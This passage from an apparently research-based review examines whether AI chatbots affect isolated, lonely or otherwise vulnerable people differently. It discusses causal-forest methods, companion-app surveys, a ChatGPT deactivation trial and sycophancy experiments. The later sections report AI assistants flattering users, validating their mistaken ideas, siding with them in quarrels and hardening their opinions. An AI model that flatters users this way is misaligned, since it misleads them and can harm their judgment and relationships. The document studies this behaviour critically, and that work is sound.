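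Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, found that standard tree-growing rules often split off a handful of people at the edge of the range, such as the very loneliest, and estimate their effect from almost no data. This happens even if a treatment affects everyone equally, and honesty does not prevent it. The estimates can be accurate on average but badly wrong for unusual people, who may be the ones a safeguard is meant for. Wager and Athey's guarantee avoids the problem by assuming that every split leaves a minimum share of people on each side, which the standard rules do not ensure.

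Honesty also has a drawback, because each tree is built from fewer people's data. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) finds that it can reduce accuracy when effects differ greatly between people, but works reasonably well when the differences are small or hard to detect. The differences in chatbot trials are probably small or hard to detect, so honest forests seem safer for them.

A causal forest estimates an effect for each participant. In *How do applied researchers use the Causal Forest?*, Rehill (2024) reviewed 133 papers and found that researchers commonly plot the distribution of these estimates. But the spread may be wide mostly because of noise, or narrow only because the forest had too little data to tell people apart. Sverdrup and colleagues advise checking the estimates on data the forest has not used and summarizing them for groups.

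### Testing groups instead of individuals

Chernozhukov and colleagues offer a more modest approach that works with any machine-learning method. Researchers randomly split the participants into two halves. They train an algorithm on the first half to predict the assistant's effect from people's traits, then use it to sort the second half into, say, five groups by predicted effect. They then estimate the real effect in each group by comparing people who had the assistant with people who did not.

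If the predictions are worthless, the effect should differ between the five groups only by chance. A related test fits a line to the real effects plotted against the predicted ones. Its slope is 1 if the predictions are perfect, and 0 if they are useless or if the effect is the same for everyone. Researchers can also compare the people in the top and bottom groups to see, for example, whether those most affected were lonelier at the start.

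The results depend partly on how the participants are divided, and a researcher could keep trying until one division gave the desired answer. The method therefore repeats the procedure with many random divisions and reports the median result. It also doubles the median p-value to allow for the extra uncertainty.

This approach requires much weaker assumptions than estimating an effect for each person, but it still needs many participants. With 1,000 participants, 500 remain for the test, so each of five groups has 100 people, with 50 in each arm. The difference between the top and bottom groups then has a standard error of about 0.28 standard deviations. Even before allowing for repeated splitting, the real difference would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Using two groups instead of five lowers that to about 0.5.

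A null result is hard to interpret because the effect may be the same for everyone, or the algorithm may have had too little data to predict who responds. Imai and Li (2022) propose similar tests in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* and warn that machine learning can miss real differences when a study measures many traits in few people.

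### Use in trials so far

Researchers have used causal forests in experiments with language models, though apparently not yet to study companionship or sycophancy. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) used one in an experiment on saving water and energy. Ashkinaze and colleagues preregistered causal forests for both of their writing experiments, which had 1,007 and 894 participants. Of the traits they examined, only familiarity with the topic remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

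That difference was large. In the first experiment, the tool made the risk feel closer than unrelated writing did, by 1.09 standard deviations among people who knew little about the topic and by 0.52 among the rest. With about 340 people in each arm, split almost evenly by familiarity, a gap of 0.57 was easy to detect. A simple preregistered comparison of the two groups also detected it, without a forest.

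The closest example in mental health is a study of automated feedback on depression screening results, not of a chatbot. In *Heterogeneity in Effects of Automated Results Feedback After Online Depression Screening*, Klee, Jaeger and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed a German trial of 946 people with at least moderate symptoms of depression, some of whom had received feedback and some of whom had not. The researchers trained a causal forest on half the participants and used it to rank the other half by how much they could be expected to benefit from feedback. The effect of feedback did not differ detectably between people ranked higher and those ranked lower.

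They take this to suggest that there were no hidden subgroups who responded differently, but the data can't rule out such subgroups. For standard feedback, the 95% confidence interval for their measure of how well the ranking worked ran from −1.62 to 0.67 points on the depression questionnaire. The lower end is about 0.4 standard deviations of the participants' initial scores in size, twice the average effect in the worked example above.

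## Do isolated and lonely people gain or lose from AI chatbots?

Isolated people are somewhat more likely than others to use chatbots for company, and people who do so tend to be less happy. This doesn't show that chatbots harm isolated people, or that they harm them more than others. Surveys mostly show who uses companion chatbots and how those people are doing. Trials are better at showing chatbots' effects, but there are few of them, and researchers have hardly tested whether the effects depend on how lonely or isolated someone was at the start.

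### Who turns to chatbots for company

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. On this platform, people chat with fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and other personas, many made by other users. The researchers asked participants how many friends and relatives they felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. These questions, taken from the Lubben scale, measure social isolation, not loneliness.

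People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. About 12% of all participants gave that reason, and the share rose by roughly 3 percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in network size. People with smaller networks were also more willing to tell chatbots personal things, but network size had no detectable link with how intensively people used chatbots.

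Even the link between network size and companionship use depended on how the researchers measured companionship use. When they classified people by how they described their relationship with the chatbot, the link fell just short of statistical significance (p = .056). In the chat histories that 237 participants donated, it disappeared. Single people were slightly less likely than people in relationships to name companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who named it, so an app could not reliably use these facts to identify people who come for companionship.

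The survey therefore modestly supports one part of the social compensation hypothesis, that people with few offline ties look for company elsewhere. The hypothesis also makes the separate claim that these people gain the most from that company.

### Whether companionship is worse for isolated people

Participants who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 lower on a six-question measure of well-being, which covered life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. The paper describes its coefficients as standardized, but typical scores of around 4.5 suggest that the 0.48 is in questionnaire points.

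Unhappy people may be more likely to want a companion, and an earlier version of the paper has some evidence of this. The companionship gap was 0.47 in a model without network size, and 0.22 in a model that included network size but not how intensively people used chatbots. The comparison is rough because the models differ in more than one way, but much of the gap may have existed before people downloaded the app.

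The gap in well-being between companionship users and other users was wider among people who used chatbots more intensively. In the earlier version's figures, well-being among people who used chatbots mainly for other reasons was about 0.29 points higher for each standard deviation increase in intensity, while among companionship users it was about the same at every level. The wider gap therefore doesn't seem to show that heavy companionship use does more damage than light use.

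Zhang and colleagues tested whether isolated people are more susceptible by checking whether the companionship gap depended on network size. They found no sign that it did (interaction = 0.07, p = .51), and they calculated that the data were about 6.5 times as probable if there was no interaction as if there was one.

This evidence is useful but not conclusive. Only about 130 participants named companionship as their main reason, and the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.14 to 0.28. At the upper end, companionship use would be associated with well-being about 0.5 points lower in people with small networks (one standard deviation below average) and with almost no difference in people with large ones. The survey provides no evidence of a difference that large, but it was too small to rule one out.

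The researchers did find an interaction between network size and intensity of use, with intense use looking better for people with fewer ties. For someone with an average network, more intense use went with higher well-being, by 0.25 points per standard deviation. The interaction was −0.11, so the slope is 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36 for someone whose network is one standard deviation below average and 0.25 − 0.11 = 0.14 for someone one standard deviation above.

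The table shows the well-being these slopes predict, compared with an average user. "Small" and "light" mean one standard deviation below average, and "large" and "intense" mean one above. Network size itself adds about 0.5 points to predicted well-being per standard deviation.

| | Light use | Intense use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | −0.86 | −0.14 | +0.72 |
| Large network | +0.36 | +0.64 | +0.28 |

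Stanford HAI's publicity article, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), gave a different impression by linking intense use among people with smaller networks to poor well-being. These users did fare worse than well-connected people (−0.14 versus 0.64), but they fared much better than light users with equally small networks. The article describes a difference in baseline risk, while its headline suggests that the chatbots caused it.

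Zhang and colleagues interpret the interaction as a possible sign that heavy use weakens the benefits of having friends. It could equally mean that heavy use makes up for not having them, because an interaction between two traits doesn't show which one changes the effect of the other. Taken at face value, the result supports social compensation, since heavy use was associated with a larger gain among less connected people.

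This is weak support, though. The intensity score combines frequency of use with things like pride in using chatbots, and people in good spirits may take more pride in their hobbies. The survey also measured people only once, so it can't rule out that people who felt better for other reasons had more energy for elaborate role-play with a favorite character.

### Feeling cared for and still feeling lonely

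An AI companion can satisfy a user without changing how lonely they are. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) reanalyzed a survey of 467 American and British adults who talked to AI for social purposes. Three quarters of them had named a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion. Latent profile analysis, which sorts people by similar patterns of answers, identified five groups, ranging from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people who felt an intimate bond with it.

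People in the more intimate groups reported much greater relatedness, the feeling of being cared for, close to someone and that one belongs. Loneliness differed only weakly between the groups. If companions fully replaced friends, the most attached users should be clearly less lonely than the rest, unless they started out much lonelier. A single survey cannot rule that out, so the result does not favor either of the internet hypotheses.

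Heavy chatbot use and loneliness don't always occur together. Sahandi and Banks cite an earlier study by Liu and colleagues that sorted users of companion chatbots into seven groups by usage, loneliness and problematic use. The groups included "Fulfilled Dependent" and "Lonely Light" users. An app that flagged everyone with long sessions would catch people in the first group and miss people in the second.

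*The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with AI. The researchers concluded that a companion intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in, because it offers so little resistance. The effects on people's lives could be good, neutral or bad. This may help explain why the same product suits one person and not another.

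If that is right, mood would moderate the effect of a companion, so people who were doing well would gain and people who were doing badly would get worse. This resembles the rich-get-richer hypothesis, with emotional health in place of friends. The idea is reasonable, but 30 interviews cannot test it, because a user who was miserable before the relationship and is more miserable now may have been getting worse anyway. All 30 interviewees were also still in their relationships, so the interviews are weak evidence about people who gave up a companion, whether because it hurt them or because they no longer needed it.

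### Following users for a year

Studies that question the same people repeatedly can show whether chatbot use comes before a change in well-being. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about 12 months later. People tended to become more attached. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217, and those who had used chatbots intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later.

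The paper has only indirect evidence for its subtitle's claim that sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being". After controlling for well-being at the start and chatbot use at follow-up, the researchers found no significant direct link between use at the start and later well-being. The link they report has two steps. People who used chatbots more at the start also used them more a year later, and people who used them more a year later had lower well-being at that time. The second step compares chatbot use and well-being measured in the same survey, so it is hard to tell which came first. The combined link was also tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

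The evidence for displacement has a similar weakness. People who used chatbots more at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time with others only at follow-up. A man whose closest friend moved away during the year might see people less, talk to his chatbot more and feel worse, even if the chatbot hadn't replaced any of his time with people. To tell whether chatbot use reduced time with others, researchers would need to know how much time people spent with others before their chatbot use changed.

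Dropout makes the results harder to trust. Sixty-three percent of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. People who returned had been less happy at the start and had used chatbots less intensively, and more of them were single. The researchers adjusted for these differences with a model of who returns, but no such model can fully show what happened during the year to people who left. The follow-up would make companionship look worse than it is if people who made friends and used their chatbots less were also less likely to keep answering surveys, or better than it is if people in crisis dropped out.

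The study recruited only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters, and half of them had used it for more than a year. The sample therefore leaves out people who tried it briefly and felt worse, and people who found it useful for a difficult fortnight and then stopped.

Zhang and colleagues list loneliness and offline support among the factors that might explain why chatbot companionship supplements human relationships for some users and goes with less human contact for others, but they do not claim to know who is most affected. Their follow-up therefore favors the idea that chatbots displace human contact over the idea that they stimulate offline friendships, but it does not favor either the hypothesis that well-connected people gain most or the hypothesis that isolated people do.

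Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, looked at whether chatbot use affects loneliness and whether loneliness affects chatbot use in more than 2,000 adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, participants from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia answered questions about both four times over a year.

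The answer depended on the measure. With a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Both results could be true, because a single question may pick up passing feelings that a broad, stable measure misses, and a stable measure leaves less change for chatbot use to predict. But a single question is also noisier, and testing two measures gives researchers two chances of finding an effect. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

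The result for the broader measure is good evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots for companionship, and that this explains part of the link between the two in ordinary surveys. It supports the claim that people look to chatbots to compensate for missing ties. The result for the single question counts against the claim that they succeed, at least on average. It does not show whether people who were already lonely were affected more than others.

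### Giving people a chatbot

Experiments that measure loneliness over short periods tend to find that chatbots relieve it. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026) saw signs in reviews of companion apps that the apps helped with loneliness, then tested this in experiments. Of the activities they compared, only interacting with another person relieved loneliness as well as an AI companion did.

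That benefit is real and could be important for someone with nobody to talk to on a bad night. It supports the part of social compensation that concerns feelings. But a trial that showed an equal benefit for everyone would not show that isolated people gain most. The comparison with another person also covers only immediate feelings, whereas a human acquaintance might call again next week, introduce the lonely person to others or help them move house. In a Stanford Social Innovation Review article on the research, De Freitas notes that older people and young men are especially likely to be lonely, and that chatbots aimed at them would need careful prompting and perhaps regulation.

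Short-term relief from an AI companion doesn't rule out later harm. In the Stanford HAI article, Yutong Zhang, who led the Character.AI studies, compares AI companionship to a "social snack." Like a snack before dinner, it could reduce someone's appetite for human company. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes both relief and later harm in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, which used social media data to approximate an experiment. One of the researchers, Talayeh Aledavood, stresses that the effects depend heavily on context. To show that the comfort causes the later distress, researchers would have to assign people to use a companion and follow them for months.

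Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, came closer to this in the four-week trial of 981 people mentioned earlier. They asked everyone to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked). A typical personal prompt asked for help reflecting on what the participant was most grateful for.

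Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialized slightly less. Chatbot use may have relieved loneliness and replaced time with other people, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, it can compare kinds of chatbot use but cannot show whether using a chatbot at all is good or bad for people, lonely or otherwise.

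The first version of the paper reported several differences between the conditions, including that people who used voice ended up a little less lonely than people who used text. But the researchers had adjusted for how long people talked each day, and the voices had led people to talk for longer, so the adjustment compared people who were no longer alike. The abstract of the revised paper reports no significant effects of the conditions. The remaining finding is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

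That link held after the researchers allowed for how lonely people were at the start. It may mean that heavy use is harmful, or that people whose month went badly talked to the chatbot more. Most participants used it very little, about five minutes a day on average, so a few heavy users with difficult months could account for much of the link.

In the first version, some traits also seemed to make people vulnerable. Participants who tended more strongly to become attached to others, and those who avoided their own emotions, were lonelier at the end than their starting scores would predict. The researchers called these analyses exploratory, and they had tested many traits against several outcomes. More fundamentally, everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so people with these traits might have become lonelier that month even without one.

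One analysis did test something close to isolation, namely whether the effect of personal conversations depended on how much people socialized at the start. Fang and colleagues reported that such conversations reduced socializing among people who already did little of it, and gave an interaction of −0.04 (p = .02). But higher scores meant more socializing, so a negative interaction would ordinarily mean that personal conversations reduced socializing more among sociable people. Because this result was one of many and the revised abstract reports no significant effects of the conditions, it probably deserves little weight in either direction.

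The loneliest participants were also somewhat less lonely by the end. The researchers explain this as regression to the mean, though it could look like social compensation. People who score unusually high on a loneliness questionnaire often took it on a bad day, and most will score closer to average next time whatever they do in between. If a study has no comparison group, a company could advertise this drop as evidence that its companion helps lonely people most.

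Overall, the trial favors neither the social compensation hypothesis nor the rich-get-richer hypothesis. Other experiments over similar periods have not found large average effects either. The paper on the deactivation trial described below cites Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), whose survey of British adults appeared earlier, as another study with limited evidence of change in psychological well-being.

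### Taking assistants away

Researchers can also learn what AI does to existing users by paying some of them to stop, as Allcott and colleagues did with Facebook. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

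Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who stopped using chatbots for two weeks (p = .03). That would move the median person to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also reported more support from others and saw more people in person. Their general mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

Most of these people were not looking for company from a chatbot. Eighty-four percent used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. The trial therefore suggests that using AI for practical tasks can also replace contact with people. When asked how their social lives had changed, some participants described going to relatives for recipes or to colleagues for ideas. In about 8% of answers, participants explicitly mentioned turning to others for help or contact they would otherwise have sought from AI. In another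 9%, they mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, and in about 42%, they reported little or no change.

This is the best evidence so far that assistants displace human contact, because people were randomly assigned to give them up. It also suggests looking beyond companion apps, since someone who would never confide in a chatbot may still ask it how to fix a tap instead of asking a neighbor, and miss the conversation they would have had.

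Uneven dropout could have biased the trial's results. The final survey was completed by 86% of the two-week group but only 74% of the one-day group. Money may explain the difference, since the bonus was $80 for two weeks without AI and $5.71 for one day. If the people who left the one-day group were the ones whose loneliness was falling, their absence would make the two-week group look better by comparison.

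Suppose that people who left the two-week group did about as well as those who stayed. Dropout would then erase the difference of 0.10 only if the 26% who left the one-day group improved by about 0.10 / 0.26 = 0.38 standard deviations more than those who stayed. That is possible but would be a surprisingly large gap. Zhao and colleagues also reweighted the participants to account for dropout and got similar estimates. The effect is probably real, although a p-value of .03 is not strong evidence against chance.

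Two weeks after the trial ended, the groups still differed in loneliness, by 0.16 standard deviations, though only about 70% of participants answered the follow-up survey. People who had given up AI for two weeks said they were still using it less, but usage records from those who shared them showed no significant difference. People may have kept up contacts they made during the break, or those who answered the survey may have been the ones who had enjoyed the break most.

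The researchers tested whether the effect depended on how much time people had previously spent with AI each day or how long they had had a ChatGPT account. Daily time made no detectable difference, but people with older accounts benefited more from stopping (p = .02). If the interaction of −0.109 refers to one standard deviation of account age, loneliness fell by about 0.21 in people whose account age was one standard deviation above average and hardly changed in people one standard deviation below.

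Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up affects long-time users more. Early adopters may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to routine, perhaps because more of them work in offices with colleagues they could ask instead. The trial can't rule out such differences, because it randomized who stopped using AI but not who had opened an account in 2023. The result for daily time is a reason not to treat hours as a simple measure of exposure, though participants estimated their own hours and all used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

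The researchers measured loneliness and social support before the trial began, but the paper's tests of who benefited more do not include loneliness or isolation. The average result therefore does not show whether isolated people would gain more or less from using AI less, and it does not support either internet hypothesis over the other. A test on the existing data would be worth doing, but it might well be inconclusive. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.045 for the average effect. If half the participants counted as isolated, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 0.09. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the two effects would have to differ by about 0.25 standard deviations, which is two and a half times the average effect.

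Isolated and lonely people could plausibly gain or lose from AI chatbots. An isolated person may have no colleague or sister to ask instead of ChatGPT. The assistant would then displace little human contact, and giving it up would only take away a source of help. But someone who speaks to very few people might also miss a single conversation lost to a chatbot more than someone who has ten a day.

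## Does flattery from an assistant change some people more than others?

Several teams have tested the effect of agreement by giving some people an assistant that sides with them and others one that doesn't. Trials that only give people a chatbot, or take one away, can't separate this effect from those of answering questions, passing the time and displacing other conversations. In the experiments that varied agreement, it usually changed people's judgments. The researchers found little sign that it changed some people much more than others, but they mostly looked at personality, demographics and experience with AI, and seldom at social ties.

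### Quarrels and apologies

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the Reddit forum described earlier, where commenters had blamed the writer. In one quarrel, a man shares the news of his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants then read an AI reply that either approved of or criticized what they had done. In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight exchanges discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to either defend or condemn the participant's conduct.

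On seven-point scales, approval made people feel more in the right, by 2.07 and 1.55 points in the imagined quarrels and 1.03 in the real ones. It also made them less willing to apologize or make amends, by 1.34 and 1.04 points in the imagined quarrels and 0.49 in the real ones. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 50% of those who got an approving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. A friendlier tone made no detectable difference to these judgments, nor did believing that a human had written the reply.

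These figures compare approval with condemnation, so they may overstate the effect of agreement relative to an even-handed reply. The researchers left out neutral replies because people tended to read them as approval. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral assistant in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. The two sets of experiments measured slightly different outcomes, but the contrast suggests that criticism produced part of the gap in the other experiments.

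### Which traits made a difference

The paper's preprint, which has the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports tests of whether the effect of flattery varied between people in the first imagined quarrel and in the live conversations. The researchers looked for differences by age, gender, ethnicity, five broad personality traits, attitude to AI, and how often and how widely people used it. They ran about 22 tests for each outcome.

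Only one interaction remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In the imagined quarrel, approval did more to convince people they were in the right if they had a more positive attitude to AI. The table shows how much the effect of approval changed with each extra point on the attitude questionnaire.

| Outcome | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +0.31 (corrected p = .002) | not significant (corrected p = .83) |
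| Willingness to make amends | −0.21 (corrected p = .051) | −0.20 (corrected p = .31) |

The results in the bottom row are more suggestive together than their individual p-values, because two separate samples gave almost the same estimate. The pooled estimate would be about 3.7 standard errors from zero. The effect of flattery may therefore really vary with a person's enthusiasm for AI.

But participants answered the attitude questions after they had seen the AI's reply. People who were persuaded by the reply may have thought better of AI as a result. They would also feel more in the right if the reply had approved of them, and less if it had criticized them. The effect of approval would then look larger among people who like AI, even if their attitude beforehand had made no difference.

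The published version also reports that, in the second imagined quarrel, approval had larger effects on people who considered the adviser objective. But people who accept an adviser's verdict will often call the adviser objective, so this perception, too, may be a result of persuasion instead of a cause. Ibrahim's team tested prior trust in AI, a cleaner measure, and found that it did not moderate any primary outcome of their longest trial.

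Cheng and colleagues conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible". That is probably right, but it doesn't mean that everyone is equally susceptible. If half the participants in the live experiment had a trait that doubled the effect of approval on feeling in the right, the analysis would have detected that difference only about half the time after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also did not test loneliness or isolation.

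The results again show that a risk factor need not be a moderator. More agreeable people were more willing to make amends in both experiments, whichever kind of reply they got. Approving replies did not shift them detectably more or less than less agreeable people.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim's team had the most direct evidence on social ties. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. The sample matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. People with an assistant talked to it twelve times over three weeks, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could be bad advice.

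People who used the sycophantic assistant became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70. The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move the median person to about the 42nd percentile. The sycophantic assistant may have made time with other people less rewarding by comparison, but it did not seem to replace that time, since its users spent as much time with others as before. People with the neutral assistant felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points with the sycophantic assistant. People's preference for taking personal advice from friends and family over AI also shrank by 0.37 points.

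Neither the strength of people's social networks nor their agreeableness moderated any of the trial's four primary outcomes: preference for AI advice, feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and rating oneself above others. Only preference for AI advice clearly changed on average. If isolated people were especially susceptible to flattery, network strength should have moderated these outcomes. But satisfaction with social interactions was not a primary outcome, so the loss of satisfaction could still have fallen mainly on people with few ties.

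The trial was also small for this purpose. It had about 340 people in each group, as in the earlier worked example, where a threefold difference in effect had only a 26% chance of being detected.

In a shorter experiment by the same team, 592 people had one conversation about a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. Those who talked to the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort to make a confidant understand them (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations) and felt less need to discuss the problem further. How close people were to the confidant made no detectable difference to these effects. But the experiment may have left out isolated people, because everyone had to name a person they would normally ask for advice, which would be hard for someone with nobody to ask.

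### Opinions and decisions

Flattery can also harden political views. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 people held short conversations with chatbots, most of them about gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare. Sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. People who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot considered it unbiased, and they rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

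Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that, in the third of these experiments, some chatbots supplied facts supporting the user's view while others only validated it. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in opinions, and validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. A safeguard that only reduced praise could therefore make an assistant less pleasant without making it much less misleading.

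An ordinary assistant may not have these effects. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that unmodified models did not shift attitudes in the political experiments. They ran their own experiment with 1,500 people, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chat, after consulting an ordinary chatbot, or after consulting one instructed to be more sycophantic.

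The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. People who leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. A more sycophantic chatbot reduced this convergence but did not leave people further apart than having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the AI would push people apart.

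Their comparison is especially relevant to isolated people. Someone with good friends might have asked one of them instead, and the friend might have argued back. Someone with nobody to ask may otherwise get no advice at all, so even a somewhat biased assistant could be an improvement. But the experiment involved sharing money with a stranger, and people may be less willing to hear the other side in a bitter quarrel with a sister.

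### Novices and regular users

Not knowing the subject may also make a person vulnerable. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to fix two faulty machine-learning programs. Each student worked on one program with a sycophantic chatbot, which went along with mistaken ideas, and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. Seventeen of the 24 did not notice the difference in sycophancy.

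The experiment shows that flattery can mislead novices, but not whether it misleads them more than experts, because every student was a novice. Experts would probably do better with the sycophantic chatbot simply because they have fewer mistaken ideas for it to endorse. In that case, they would be less exposed to bad agreement. Novices would be more susceptible only if the same false endorsement harmed their judgment more than it harmed experts' judgment.

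Experience with chatbots seemed to protect the students from sycophancy. Bo and colleagues scored them on how confidently they held correct beliefs about the task. Sycophancy lowered the score by about 22 points among lighter chatbot users and by only about 4 among heavier users. But 15 of the 24 students used chatbots daily, so at most nine were lighter users, and the difference was only about twice its standard error. The effect of sycophancy on a simple count of correct beliefs did not differ detectably between the two groups.

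Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern in their much larger sample. AI advice brought people's choices closer together if they used AI at least weekly (p = .02 for the difference from less frequent users). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users have learned to discount an assistant's flattery. But this comparison was between advice and no advice, so regular users may also be better at getting useful information out of AI. In the experiments on quarrels, frequency of use was not a significant moderator.

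Experience with AI and enthusiasm for it often go together, but experience seems to go with lower susceptibility to flattery and enthusiasm with higher. If both patterns are real, the most susceptible user would be an enthusiastic newcomer, whether lonely or surrounded by friends. The evidence is too thin to base a safeguard on, but a company could easily test the idea because it already knows how long each person has had an account.

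### Do people choose flattery?

People may also differ in how much flattery they seek out. In the last of Ibrahim's experiments, 500 people had three exchanges each with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. In the experiments on quarrels, people also trusted the approving AI more and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

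Other results suggest that this appetite has a limit. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 398 people debated policy or got feedback on emails with one of four versions of a model. They rated a version told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the default. They rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the default, but with only about 50 people per version in each study, the studies could easily have missed a modest preference.

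These findings are consistent if ordinary assistants already flatter most people about as much as they want. On one benchmark that Naveed and Fain used, the default model agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the version that put accuracy first. Ibrahim's participants could not choose an ordinary assistant, and an extra step had removed validating language from the neutral one.

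Almost half of those participants preferred something other than the sycophantic assistant. If people who feel misunderstood elsewhere are the most likely to choose it, they will get more flattery than others wherever companies let users pick a personality. That extra exposure would put them at greater risk, even if the same amount of flattery affects everyone equally.

### Broad effects or weak tests?

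Ibrahim's team take their results to mean that sycophancy affects the median user and not only a vulnerable few. The average effect doesn't establish this, because a loss of 1.9 points in a tenth of people would lower average satisfaction as much as a loss of 0.19 in everyone. The team found no evidence that the effect varied with the traits they tested, but this makes a concentrated loss less likely only if those traits would have identified that tenth.

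Researchers could look for such a group in the trial's public data without knowing what its members have in common. If a tenth of people lost 1.9 points, scores would be more spread out in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The spread would be about a sixth larger if the loss was unrelated to how satisfied people would otherwise have been. A trial of this size would probably detect that difference.

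Theory gives some support to the idea that flattery affects a broad range of people. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which even a perfectly rational reasoner can become trapped in a false belief when an AI keeps validating it. Conlon and Schwardmann's model is more reassuring, because people who know how much an assistant flatters can correct for it. In their account, the effect depends on whether people expect the flattery, which needn't have much to do with how many friends they have.

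The null result for social networks is fair evidence that flattery doesn't affect only people with nobody to contradict it, but hardly any evidence against a substantial difference between isolated people and others. The earlier table gives a rough guide for preference for AI advice, where the average effect was close to 0.20 standard deviations. The chance of a null result is 95% if isolated people are no more susceptible than others, 74% if flattery affects them three times as much, and 26% if it affects them alone. A null result is therefore between three and four times as likely if susceptibility is equal as if only isolated people are affected, but only about 1.3 times as likely as if the effect on them is three times as large.

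The samples are also a problem, because most participants came from Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in research. They may not be unusually healthy or sociable, since someone who answers surveys for money may well spend a lot of time at home alone. But a person in crisis is unlikely to sign up for and complete twelve scheduled conversations. The researchers who studied live quarrels also sensibly chose low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. Their results are therefore weak evidence about people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, for whom an assistant's agreement could be far more dangerous.

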